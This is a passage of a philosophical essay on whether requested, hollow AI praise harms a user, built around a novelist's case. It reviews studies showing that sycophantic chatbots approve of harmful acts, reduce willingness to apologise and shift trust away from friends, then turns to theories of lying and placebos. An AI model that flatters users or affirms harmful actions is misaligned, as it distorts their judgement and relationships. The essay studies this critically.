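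Whether the premise about self-respect is true depends on what self-respect is. Blank (2015), in *Mary Astell on Flattery and Self-Esteem*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Sachs. Self-esteem is a person's assessment of her own qualities, while self-respect is an attitude of demanding respect for her wishes and rights. Sachs thinks someone with a very low opinion of her qualities can still stand up for herself. The novelist has a low opinion of her chapter, but she told the assistant exactly what she wanted and got it, so she seems to have self-respect in this sense.

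Mary Astell, who wrote about women's education in the 1690s, gives the critic a better argument. She thought that men's flattery taught women to prize their power to attract men and to undervalue their minds and their virtue. Blank concludes that flattery can damage self-respect through self-esteem, because a woman who is wrong about what is valuable in her can't defend her real interests. A single compliment that the novelist wrote herself is unlikely to change what she values, but a year of them might, if she came to care more about being praised for her chapters than about writing good ones.

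Lacking self-respect also has to be bad for her, not merely unattractive. Hooker, who leaves moral goodness off his list, could deny this. But *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* describes views on which vice is an objective bad and virtue is only its absence, and anyone who holds such a view could accept the premise. Even then, one request on a bad night is weak evidence of a vice, because a vice is normally a settled trait.

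The philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits are more concerned with the flatterer's vice. In a talk announced in Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, Turner argues that AI sycophancy is an Aristotelian vice that produces both moral harms and epistemic harms, which damage people's ability to know the truth. The word "vice" fits awkwardly because, as Eisikovits and Turner say in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, a summary of their February 2026 paper, calling an AI sycophantic describes its behavior and not its character. Their case therefore rests mainly on the harms.

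They argue that people make worse decisions when they are told what they want to hear, which is a reason to worry about praise the night before the novelist decides about her job. They also describe a suspicion that spoils the pleasure of being flattered, such as "Are my jokes really that hilarious?" The man with the warning may well feel this, but the novelist has nothing to be suspicious about. Over time, they argue, constant praise makes people worse at noticing their own weaknesses and gives them bad habits for dealing with other people, who disagree with them and are sometimes boring. These are good reasons to worry about the year of nightly requests, particularly since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found effects on people's relationships after one conversation. But these arguments concern what praise leads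 to, or what it does to a continuing relationship, so they don't show that one evening's comfort is bad in itself.

### From a lullaby to a deathbed

If enjoying praise one knows to be hollow shows a lack of self-respect, then so do many ordinary comforts.

A father sings to his daughter every night that she is the loveliest girl in the world. He would sing it to any child of his, and by the age of seven she knows that other fathers sing it too. She still likes to hear it. She seems to be enjoying her father's voice and company rather than the praise, which shows that people can enjoy words of praise without enjoying them as a verdict.

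When a best man toasts a couple as the handsomest in the county, they know he would have said this about any couple, and it would be odd for them to feel degraded by it. Eylon and Heyd allow for such cases, saying that mere politeness is a matter of convention and not subject to the norm of truth, and that cultures differ in how much exaggeration they accept. The novelist can't appeal to an established custom. But if the toast is harmless because custom makes it clear to everyone that it isn't a verdict, her own instruction makes it at least as clear to her that the praise she receives isn't one.

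A coach who tells every player "you've got this" is a less useful comparison, because saying it may calm a nervous player and so help make it true. The novelist has already written her chapter, and an assistant can't improve it by calling it wonderful. The coach's words are closer to what she might want before starting the next chapter.

When neighbors tell a widow that her bad-tempered husband was a lovely man, she may know that they would have said so whatever he was like, but it comforts her that they came. The critic can fairly point out that the neighbors, like the people behind the lullaby and the toast, really care about the person they are speaking to, even if their words are hollow. There may be no such care behind the assistant's compliment.

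An imagined case can test whether that matters. An amateur painter in the last week of his life knows that his watercolors are poor. Late one night, when nobody else is awake, he asks an assistant to tell him that they are wonderful, and the praise comforts him. He will not paint again, so he has no use for criticism, and he has no time to form a habit. If the argument were sound, this comfort would be bad for him in itself, and if it were bad enough to outweigh the pleasure, he would have been better off lying there in silence, which is very hard to believe.

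We may still wish that he didn't need the comfort, or that he had something better. His daughter could tell him truthfully that he painted every Sunday for thirty years and that she kept the picture of the harbor. He could take pleasure in that as something good, so even a radical hybrid theorist would count it as a benefit. But the assistant's compliment doesn't become a harm because her words would be better, just as his painkillers wouldn't become a harm because a visit from her would be better.

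If there is a mistake in the argument, it is probably in the step from enjoying such praise to lacking self-respect.

### Comfort, play and one ideal of character

A defender of the comfort could also argue that comfort or play belongs on the list. Reichlin mentions play among the items philosophers disagree about. He counts something as an objective good only if most people want it most of the time, most people who have it are glad of it, the satisfaction lasts, people can come to appreciate it even if they once overlooked it, and they miss it badly when it is gone. Play has a reasonable chance of meeting these conditions. If the novelist is playing with the thought of a wonderful chapter, as the imagination account suggests, then her evening includes a small measure of an objective good as well as some pleasure.

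A single instance of comfort probably doesn't last long enough to count as a good on an objective list. Having somewhere to turn for comfort might, since people rely on it for years, often don't notice it, and miss it badly when it is gone. But people normally turn to other people, and it is doubtful how far an assistant can fill that role.

A more general objection is that the argument from self-respect makes one ideal of character a condition of living well. Eylon and Heyd admire a person with the inner resources to assess her own merits realistically, so that she isn't desperate for praise. Many people would like to be like that, but others manage well by relying on their friends, and someone who never heard a kind word from her parents may find self-sufficiency much harder.

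Reichlin discusses a related objection, that objective lists alienate people from their own desires. He answers that people generally want the goods on the list, or would be glad of them if they had them. This defends knowledge and friendship well, but it doesn't obviously help someone who wants to add indifference to flattery. Reichlin quotes the philosopher Guy Fletcher's observation that when people say what they want for those they love, they typically name health, pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Parents do want their children to have self-respect, but they mostly mean that they don't want other people to push them around. The novelist can enjoy her compliment and still have that kind of self-respect.

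### Whether an assistant can be any part of a friend

Almost every objective-list theory includes friendship, and hollow praise from a friend can be an act of friendship. It is much less clear whether praise from an assistant can be even a small part of a friendship.

Aristotle distinguished friendships of utility, of pleasure and of virtue. The Prindle Institute (2025) describes a friend of utility as someone who provides something useful but doesn't care about your well-being. An assistant can be useful and pleasant, so it can supply much of what people get from the two lesser kinds. Eisikovits and Turner argue that it can't supply the third, which needs trust and equality. A sycophant doesn't tell us the truth, so we can't trust it, and it doesn't meet us as an equal. Astell thought that we can recognize true friends by how they treat our favorite fault, which "is what they chiefly strike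 at", while the flatterer soothes it.

Some users agree. In the YouTube comments studied in *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, people on different sides of the debate worried that AI companions validate users without ever challenging them. One commenter was glad that her husband disagreed with her, because she didn't want to live in an "echo chamber". Other comments complicated this criticism. *When the market asks no price* similarly argues that empathy requires an independent perspective, which may differ from a person's own view of herself. An assistant that repeats the novelist's chosen words back to her has not offered that perspective.

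But the complaint about trust applies mainly to an assistant that flatters people who haven't asked for it. If the novelist's assistant praises her tonight because she told it to, and gives her honest notes at the weekend because she asks for them, she has no reason to distrust it. Friends do the same for each other. She may also get some of what people value in friendship, such as being able to admit that she is miserable about the chapter and getting a patient answer at midnight.

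But a friend who says "it's wonderful" on request has an opinion and holds it back for the novelist's sake. She could have been too tired to respond, or refused, so her hollow praise is evidence that she cares, though not evidence about the chapter. Eisikovits and Turner hold that AI systems are not, so far, aware of anything. If they are right, the assistant doesn't care about the novelist, and their exchange can contain at most her half of a friendship. That may be worth having on a lonely evening, but it doesn't count as the mutual love on Parfit's list.

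The compliment doesn't reduce her contact with friends either, unless she would otherwise have called one. The Prindle Institute contrasts having an AI companion with using AI as a tool for meeting people, for example to find local events or draft an invitation. An assistant might do more for the novelist's friendships by helping her write to an old classmate who also writes than by praising her chapters for a year.

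## What AI validation does to users over time

Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can agree that a year of nightly praise is bad for the novelist if it makes her lose friends or finish fewer chapters, and good for her if it keeps her writing when she would have stopped. To apply any of these theories, we need evidence about how validation affects people after the conversation ends. Researchers have begun to collect it, but mostly by testing chatbots that approve of people's behavior rather than their writing.

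### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models approve of what users do, then tested how that approval affects people. For the measurement, they used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They report that, on average, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans."

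The 49 percent figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On the requests for advice, people approved 39 percent of the time, and the models' average lead over them was 48. A lead of 48 points puts the models at 87 percent, whereas a 48 percent increase would put them at only 58. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen posts whose writers lost the vote, so a ratio can't be calculated. The models approved in 51 percent of those cases, and they approved of 47 percent of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49. The figure therefore seems to mean about 49 more approvals per hundred replies, and to be based on the assumption that people would have approved of none of the harmful acts.

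Those hundred replies also exclude any that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice were counted.

Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or sided with the Reddit readers who had blamed them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things. The table shows how much the ratings differed between people who got approval and people who got disapproval.

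| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them, as the novelist has about her chapter. But the effects extended beyond rating scales to what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Three quarters of those who had read disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read approval. Neither a warm tone nor a label saying a human wrote the response changed its influence on people's judgment, although they trusted it more with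 the label.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies for approval. The figures therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the novelist's case, this is like comparing hollow praise with candor rather than with silence.

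People rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted their source 6 to 9 percent more in most comparisons, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it. The paper's title says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but the evidence is what people said, right after one exchange, about returning.

### Three weeks of approval

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence about longer use, from a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot that actively agreed with them, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The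 researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, so that approval could do some damage. They had to run the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove leftover validation.

The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, again using *d*.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.19 weaker | Yes |
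| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. That is a small effect, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for human advice showed a reliable difference. We also can't tell from this comparison alone whether satisfaction fell in the sycophantic group or rose in the neutral group.

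People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their friends, even though they saw them just as often and felt about as well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not how understood people felt. They also tested a rival explanation, that sycophantic chatbots turn users against people they have quarreled with. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation did not make users blame the other person more.

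The full title adds that human contact feels more effortful "over time", but the evidence about effort comes from another experiment, in which 592 people had one conversation each. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). These were predictions about a conversation that hadn't taken place, but they suggest one way an evening of praise could harm the novelist, by making her feel that she no longer needs to call her old classmate.

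The sycophantic chatbot also had benefits. Its users felt better and more understood after each conversation than users of the other chatbots did, and they felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored well above the neutral one for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and for recognizing people's strengths (*d* = 0.73). Other participants said they wanted these kinds of support much more from people than from machines.

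But the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on people's general emotional well-being, so the good moments didn't add up to greater happiness. This casts doubt on the hedonist's sum, in which a year of pleasant evenings came to 2,920 units, because it suggests that the pleasure either fades fast or is offset by something else. It casts just as much doubt on the hedonist's case against candor, because people who spent three weeks with a chatbot that questioned everything they said weren't measurably unhappier than people whose chatbot agreed with them.

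### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

People tend to choose the sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mainly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

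Hall and Hart, in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, tested what people give up by choosing an AI that agrees with them. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes how 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model in its default state. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. People with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Feeling that one has learned something isn't a test of learning, so they may have learned more or may just have had more to argue with.

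The default model was close to the validating one on both liking and depth of thought. So if the novelist had pasted in her chapter without asking for anything, she might have received almost as much praise, with less reason to discount it.

Validation doesn't always make people more certain. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain ran, the type of assistant did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions. People who talked to the accuracy-first assistant were more likely to lose some confidence than those who talked to the one with no special instructions.

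The harm is likely to be greatest when someone is about to act. In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. Lee's article also cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counseling, and 17.8 percent of that group said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't record whether the AI had merely agreed with them, but the novelist who asks for praise the night before she decides whether to resign is a plausible case.

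### What users say validation has done for them

Some of the strongest evidence of benefit comes from users. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognize abuse, get through a mental health crisis or manage autistic meltdowns. Some credited it with saving their lives. One user, who worked in mental health, argued that GPT-4o did more than call people wonderful, because it told them that getting this far was already remarkable or that asking for help had taken courage. Another compared the validation to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's idea of unconditional positive regard, which means accepting clients regardless of what they do.

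Neither unconditional regard nor hollow praise depends on merit, but a therapist can accept a client completely without calling a weak chapter wonderful. It may also be true that asking for help took courage. So some of what these users value is encouragement that is true, which the novelist's assistant could also have given her.

We should take the accounts seriously, because a person who says a conversation got her through the night is describing something a weekly questionnaire could easily miss. But we can't learn from them how the same people would have fared with kind but less flattering replies, and people who lost friends without noticing why would not have posted about it. About 1.4 percent of the discussion concerned addiction, and some users described depending emotionally on the validation.

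Trials of chatbot companions give less reason for optimism. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a highly supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults by the economic research network CESifo, which found that chatbots may make people feel better about the conversation but lonelier.

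These trials measured loneliness over weeks, not comfort on a bad evening. Praise may be worth having at midnight when nobody else is awake, even if it doesn't cure loneliness. But the trials are evidence against the hope that months of such evenings would make the novelist less lonely.

### Praise and the next draft

Praise might also benefit the novelist by motivating her to keep writing. *The Future of Feedback* (2026), which discusses AI feedback in education, describes the evidence on praise as mixed. Praise can strengthen people's motivation and commitment to a goal when it recognizes something they control, such as effort or strategy, or signals progress. But some studies have linked praise to less effort and worse performance. "It's wonderful, no notes" doesn't mention anything the novelist did or how she has progressed, so it is not the kind of praise most likely to help. A true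 remark that the dialogue has improved since the last draft would be more likely to help.

Du and colleagues predict, from theory rather than a trial, that AI praise will at first raise people's confidence in their abilities, but that those who receive it constantly may start to disregard criticism. Naveed and Fain's email experiment offers a little direct evidence: people expanded their drafts more after feedback from the accuracy-first assistant than from the mildly sycophantic one. Since the final emails did not differ significantly in quality, the flattered writers may have skipped work that wasn't worth doing, though a novelist who skips a revision probably loses more.

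Knowing where feedback comes from can also affect effort. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), some programming students were told that their feedback came from an AI and others that a human teaching assistant had written it. Students who believed the teaching assistant had written it did best, those who doubted this did worst, and those told it came from an AI fell in between. The finding is exploratory, and the doubters may have differed from the believers in other ways. If it holds up, it suggests that feedback discourages people more when they think someone is misleading them about its source than when they know it comes from a machine, as the novelist does.

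Asking an assistant to rewrite her chapter may harm the novelist's persistence more than asking it for praise, if findings about other tasks also hold for fiction. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had an AI solve tasks for them were less likely to persist with later tasks than people who used it to aid their understanding or didn't use it. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but they had performed similarly beforehand.

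### How much applies to someone who asked

Most people in these experiments didn't ask for validation and didn't know they were getting it regardless of what they had done. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't tell participants which kind of chatbot they were using. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the sycophantic model as "objective," "fair" or "honest."

That mistake seems to have made the effects worse. In the experiment with human and AI labels, approval had more influence on people who thought its source was objective. They became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. The novelist can't think her compliment is objective, because she dictated it, so it should distort her judgment less than theirs. But it is unclear from the label experiment whether a general warning about flattery is enough to reduce its influence.

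The effect on friendships is more likely to carry over to users who know the praise is hollow. In the three-week study, the shift from friends to the chatbot for advice was linked to feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a good mood, but not to becoming more certain. Warnings about sycophancy didn't reliably reduce the feeling of being understood, so someone could discount every compliment and still come to find her friends hard work. The novelist may not feel understood by words she chose herself, but she may get used to a chatbot that does what she asks at once, and then notice how often her friends want to talk about something else.

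The novelist's comfort may also be weaker than theirs, because she knows that the praise comes from an AI and that it is hollow. *Managing Anger* (2026) describes an "AI Label Effect", in which AI help with seeing an upsetting event differently works less well when people know it comes from an AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues also chose situations in which approval could do real harm, whereas the novelist is not about to do anything unwise on the single evening. If she is isolated, that gives no clear reason to expect a different result, because the main effects in the three-week study were no stronger among people with weaker social networks.

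### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions by giving people like the novelist the praise they ask for and following them for long enough. They would recruit people who are partway through writing a book and say they would sometimes like praise regardless of merit, because someone who asks for praise on an experimenter's instructions may not want it.

Each writer would agree to be randomly assigned a request to send to the assistant after every writing session for eight weeks. One group would ask it to call the pages wonderful regardless of their quality, a second would ask it to praise only what truly worked, and a third would ask for its actual assessment. A fourth group would write without an assistant, for comparison. A fifth would receive the same compliments as the first, but without asking for them or knowing that they were automatic. Comparing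 the first and fifth groups would show how much difference asking and knowing make. Professional editors would check a sample of the replies, because an assistant told to mention only real strengths might invent some.

The researchers would need to measure more than writers' mood right after a compliment. They could ask them by phone at random times how they felt, and record how much they wrote, how much they revised and how they got on with their friends. Each week, writers could bet on the score a blind reader would give their latest pages, which would show whether praise they had requested was slowly raising their opinion of their work. In the last week, everyone would receive a critical letter from an editor, and the researchers would count how many of its points each writer acted on. The researchers would then take away the assistant and repeat the measurements two months later.

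Researchers could not ethically get people to quit their jobs because of a hollow compliment. They could instead study a smaller decision, such as whether to pay to enter a competition that only strong manuscripts have a chance of winning.

The researchers would need about 393 writers in each group at the end of the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.20 difference in social satisfaction. If 15 percent dropped out, they would need to start with about 2,300 in all. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many writers. The researchers should also decide in advance how small a difference they would treat as no effect, so that an inconclusive result isn't mistaken for a reassuring one.

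If the writers who asked an assistant for praise were happier throughout the day than those without an assistant, and wrote and saw their friends as much, the habit would be a benefit compared with having no assistant. It could still be a harm compared with true encouragement, if that made people just as happy and their chapters better. If the better mood had faded by morning and the writers had stopped revising, even a hedonist would advise the novelist to give up the habit. The answer might be different for some people, which averages could hide, so the researchers should recruit enough writers who grew up without praise, or who have nobody to read their drafts, to analyze them separately.

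## Whether agreed pretense is still dishonest

Even if that trial found that writers who ask for hollow praise are happier, keep their friends and go on revising, some people would still object to the novelist's compliment because the assistant called a weak chapter wonderful. They think honesty matters apart from its effects, and that a falsehood doesn't become honest because somebody asked for it. Whether they are right depends on what makes a false statement dishonest and how much of that a listener can waive.

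### Lying and deceiving

Under the most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is somewhere else tells his guards that the comrade is hiding in the cemetery, where they then find him. The prisoner still lied. A lie also doesn't have to succeed, so a girl who falsely says she has no homework has lied even if nobody believes her.

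On the usual definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause or sustain a false belief in them, so a failed attempt is not deception. A person can deceive without saying anything false, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

By these definitions, the assistant neither lies to the novelist nor deceives her, because its reply isn't meant to make her believe that the chapter is wonderful, and she doesn't believe it. The exchange is a shared pretense, in which both parties understand that what is said is not offered as true. Someone making a sincere assertion says what they believe, and a liar pretends to do so. A husband who thinks his wife's new dress is ugly and tells her it looks good is lying, however kindly, because she asked him a question and he presents his words as the answer.

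The man with the general warning also receives the praise as an answer, and nothing in the conversation marks it as pretense. If a person had sent him the same praise without thinking the chapter good, hoping he would believe it, the praise would be a lie even if he discounted it.

Even if an assistant has no beliefs or intentions, and so can't strictly lie, we can still ask whether a person who typed the same words in the same circumstances would be lying, and whether the user comes away with a false belief.

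### Falsehoods that fool nobody

The novelist's defense so far depends on the idea that lying requires an intention to deceive, which many philosophers now reject. Thomas Carson imagines a student who tells a dean that he didn't cheat. The student is happy for the dean to know that he did, but the dean punishes only students who admit it. The student isn't trying to deceive anyone, yet he seems to be lying. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. If it is a real lie, the novelist's compliment might be one too.

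Those who think a person can lie without intending to deceive need another way to tell lies from jokes and plays, and whether the assistant lies to the novelist depends on which they choose. Carson says that a liar guarantees the truth of a statement. He considers two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his position. When one says "That's the highest I can go," he guarantees nothing, so he isn't lying. The assistant guarantees nothing to the novelist either, because she told it what to say.

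Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe." He says a lie has to be believable to someone who knows only the statement. The compliment passes that test, because a friend who saw a screenshot of the reply without the request would probably take it seriously. But many lines in plays pass it too, and Carson complains that Sorensen never fully explains what an assertion is.

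Andreas Stokke's definition of lying is the most awkward for the novelist. He thinks a liar says something she believes to be false and proposes that everyone accept it for the purposes of the conversation. The student wants the dean to proceed as if he were innocent. The novelist and her assistant arguably accept, for one evening, that the chapter is wonderful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Stokke. Two party guests may keep talking about "the man drinking a martini" when both know it isn't a martini. If going along with a falsehood in this way is enough for assertion, open pretenses are assertions, which is hard to accept. If it isn't, the student may not be asserting anything either.

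Krstić (2021) makes a better case for non-deceptive lies by separating falsehoods that everyone already knows to be false from those that a tell-tale sign gives away. In one example, a murderer is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police knock. Pinocchio wants to betray him but is afraid to do so openly, so he can deny that the man is there and rely on the police to notice his nose. Krstić concludes that lies of this kind are genuine lies, although the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. This is plausible, because Pinocchio has to present his denial as a real answer or the murderer will notice. The novelist hasn't asked a question, and nobody in her conversation needs the compliment to pass for an answer. If she had sincerely asked "Is it wonderful?", the same reply would be very different.

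On the other side, Hazlett, in *Truthfulness without Truth*, argues that bald-faced lies are only mock lies. He compares them to attacking a prime minister with a foam baseball bat, which insults him without injuring him, because it suggests that he is vulnerable to a real attack. Hollow praise can be insulting in the same way, for example if a rival smirked and called the novelist's chapter wonderful. But the novelist set up this pretense herself, so she has no more reason to be insulted than an actor hit with a foam bat in a fight he has rehearsed.

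Hazlett also explains what is bad about real lies, which seems more important than who is right about the word. In his view, a lie is a kind of false promise, because it invites someone to rely on a statement that the speaker knows will let them down. Following Kant, he says that this involves people in a transaction they cannot consent to. He imagines a nervous tennis player, Karen, who will play badly unless she believes that she and her opponent are evenly matched. Telling her so may be the right thing to do, and the false belief is good for her, but there is still something bad about it, since we would prefer to give her confidence without lying. Karen can't agree to the lie, because it wouldn't work if she knew about it, whereas the novelist knows her compliment is hollow and came up with the idea herself.

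So even if Stokke's definition is correct and the compliment is a lie, it lacks what Hazlett thinks makes lies bad. Someone who still finds it dishonest could cite Aquinas, who held that even a falsehood told as a joke is a lie. But according to the encyclopedia, no contemporary philosopher defends that position.

### Where nobody presumes truthfulness

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin takes an unusually strict view of lying. As Hatzis (2019) explains in *Lying, Speech and Impersonal Harm*, she thinks a lie need not deceive anyone or be meant to. A speaker lies if she deliberately asserts what she doesn't believe, in a context that objectively presents it as true and as believed. Her theory can still make room for the novelist, because fiction isn't presented that way. We have access to other people's minds only through what they tell us, and Shiffrin thinks each lie damages that access for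 everyone.

She makes an exception for what she calls suspended contexts, in which we don't presume that speakers are being truthful. Such a context must serve some valuable purpose that depends on suspending the presumption, and both the suspension and the reason for it must be publicly available. Her examples include social etiquette, protecting privacy, and answering a murderer who asks where his victim is. She doesn't count false statements made in these contexts as lies.

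The novelist's request makes the suspension public, because anyone who reads the whole exchange can see that the praise isn't an assessment, and why. A private intention would not be enough. Hazlett recounts a story in which Francis of Assisi tells a pursuer that his quarry "did not pass this way" while pointing the opposite way under his cloak. Hazlett concludes that Francis lied, though permissibly, because speakers can't change what they assert by doing something their listeners can't see. For the same reason, a company can't turn praise the man didn't request into a performance by deciding internally that its assistant's compliments are only a manner of speaking.

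It is less clear that comforting the novelist requires suspending truthfulness. If true encouragement would have comforted her just as well, the pretense was unnecessary. But if she enjoys the game of being told that a weak chapter is wonderful, a truthful reply can't provide that.

According to Simpson's review of Shiffrin's book, *Speech Matters*, she thinks we may tell the murderer a falsehood about where his victim is, but may not put on an elaborate act of helping him. She also denies that psychology experiments are suspended contexts, because universities are supposed to stand for knowledge and reliable ways of passing it on. One could similarly argue that an assistant which huge numbers of people consult for facts should never say false things, even by agreement. Shiffrin worries that lies in general damage trust by "ambiguating signals that function well only when fairly clear." If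 the assistant says "wonderful" as a performance on Friday and as an assessment on Sunday, the novelist has less reason to trust the assessment unless they can tell the two apart.

A user can tell hollow praise from other praise when she asked for the hollow praise herself. The subjects of a deceptive experiment didn't ask to be deceived, so they don't have this clue.

Hatzis thinks Shiffrin makes trust look too fragile. Her suspended contexts cover so much of social life that we would already have stopped believing each other if falsehoods did as much damage as she fears. He suggests that people learn to recognize signs of sincerity and can live with a mixture of truth and falsehood. This is more reassuring about friends, whose faces and voices reveal a lot, than about an assistant, which may use exactly the same words for praise it was told to give and praise that reflects the work.

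### Plays, magic tricks and make-believe

An actor who says on stage that he is dying does not lie to the audience, because they have agreed to hear falsehoods as part of the play. But he would be lying if he spoke a line about his short life to convince them that he himself was seriously ill. He would then be using the play to deceive them about something outside it.

Stage magic involves more than pretense, because a good magician makes the audience believe a coin is in one hand when it is in the other. The audience has agreed to be deceived without knowing which of their beliefs will be false. The novelist has agreed to less, since she knows exactly which statement is hollow. The man with the warning is more like the magician's audience, because he knows there is some flattery but not where it is. Unlike them, though, he didn't agree to be deceived.

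The philosopher Kendall Walton modeled his theory of fiction on children's games of make-believe. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a child who shouts "There's a bear in the bushes!" is not lying, and he is right within the game if there is a stump there. Walton calls the stumps props. The assistant's words could also be a prop, in a game where the novelist and the assistant pretend that an enthusiastic reader has just finished the chapter.

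Players also say things they mean. In the bear game, "Watch out for the nettles" is a real warning, and a child who made it up to frighten the others would be lying. Suppose the assistant writes, "It's wonderful, and literary agents are desperate for books like this." The novelist may enjoy the first half as play and believe the second. If agents aren't looking for such books, the assistant has misled her about something she might act on, and her request doesn't excuse this because she asked only for the first half.

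Some philosophers, called fictionalists, extend the idea of make-believe to every conversation with a chatbot. They think users treat the chatbot as a character in a story, who seems to have opinions although nothing real holds them. That may describe fairly well what many people do, but it doesn't rule out dishonesty in what the character says. A cartoon doctor in a health leaflet is fictional, but the dose it recommends should still be correct. People ask the same assistant about doses and about their chapters, so it is the novelist's request for a performance that makes the compliment one.

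### Pills that patients know are empty

Medicine provides the closest test of whether something can help people who know it is empty. An open-label placebo is a pill with no active ingredient that a doctor describes as such. Doctors widely believed that placebos worked only if patients thought they were real medicine. In a three-week trial, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, gave open-label placebos to people with irritable bowel syndrome and compared them with patients who received no pills but had similar contact with staff. *Can an Open-Label Placebo Be as Effective as a Deceptive Placebo?* recounts that the patients learned the pills were like sugar pills and heard an explanation lasting about 15 minutes. Those who took the placebos improved more than the untreated patients, and 59 percent reported adequate relief, a rate comparable to those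 for drugs then in use.

There is now much more evidence, and the average effect is small. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomized trials with 4,648 participants. The effects in the table are on roughly the same scale as *d*, and positive numbers favor the placebo.

| Results included | Comparisons | Effect (95% interval) |
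|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.44) |
| What people reported about themselves | 55 | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) |
| Objective measurements | 17 | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| People with a diagnosed condition | 24 | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.57) |
| Generally healthy people | 39 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.42) |
| With an encouraging explanation | 55 | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.47) |
| Without one | 8 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.46) |

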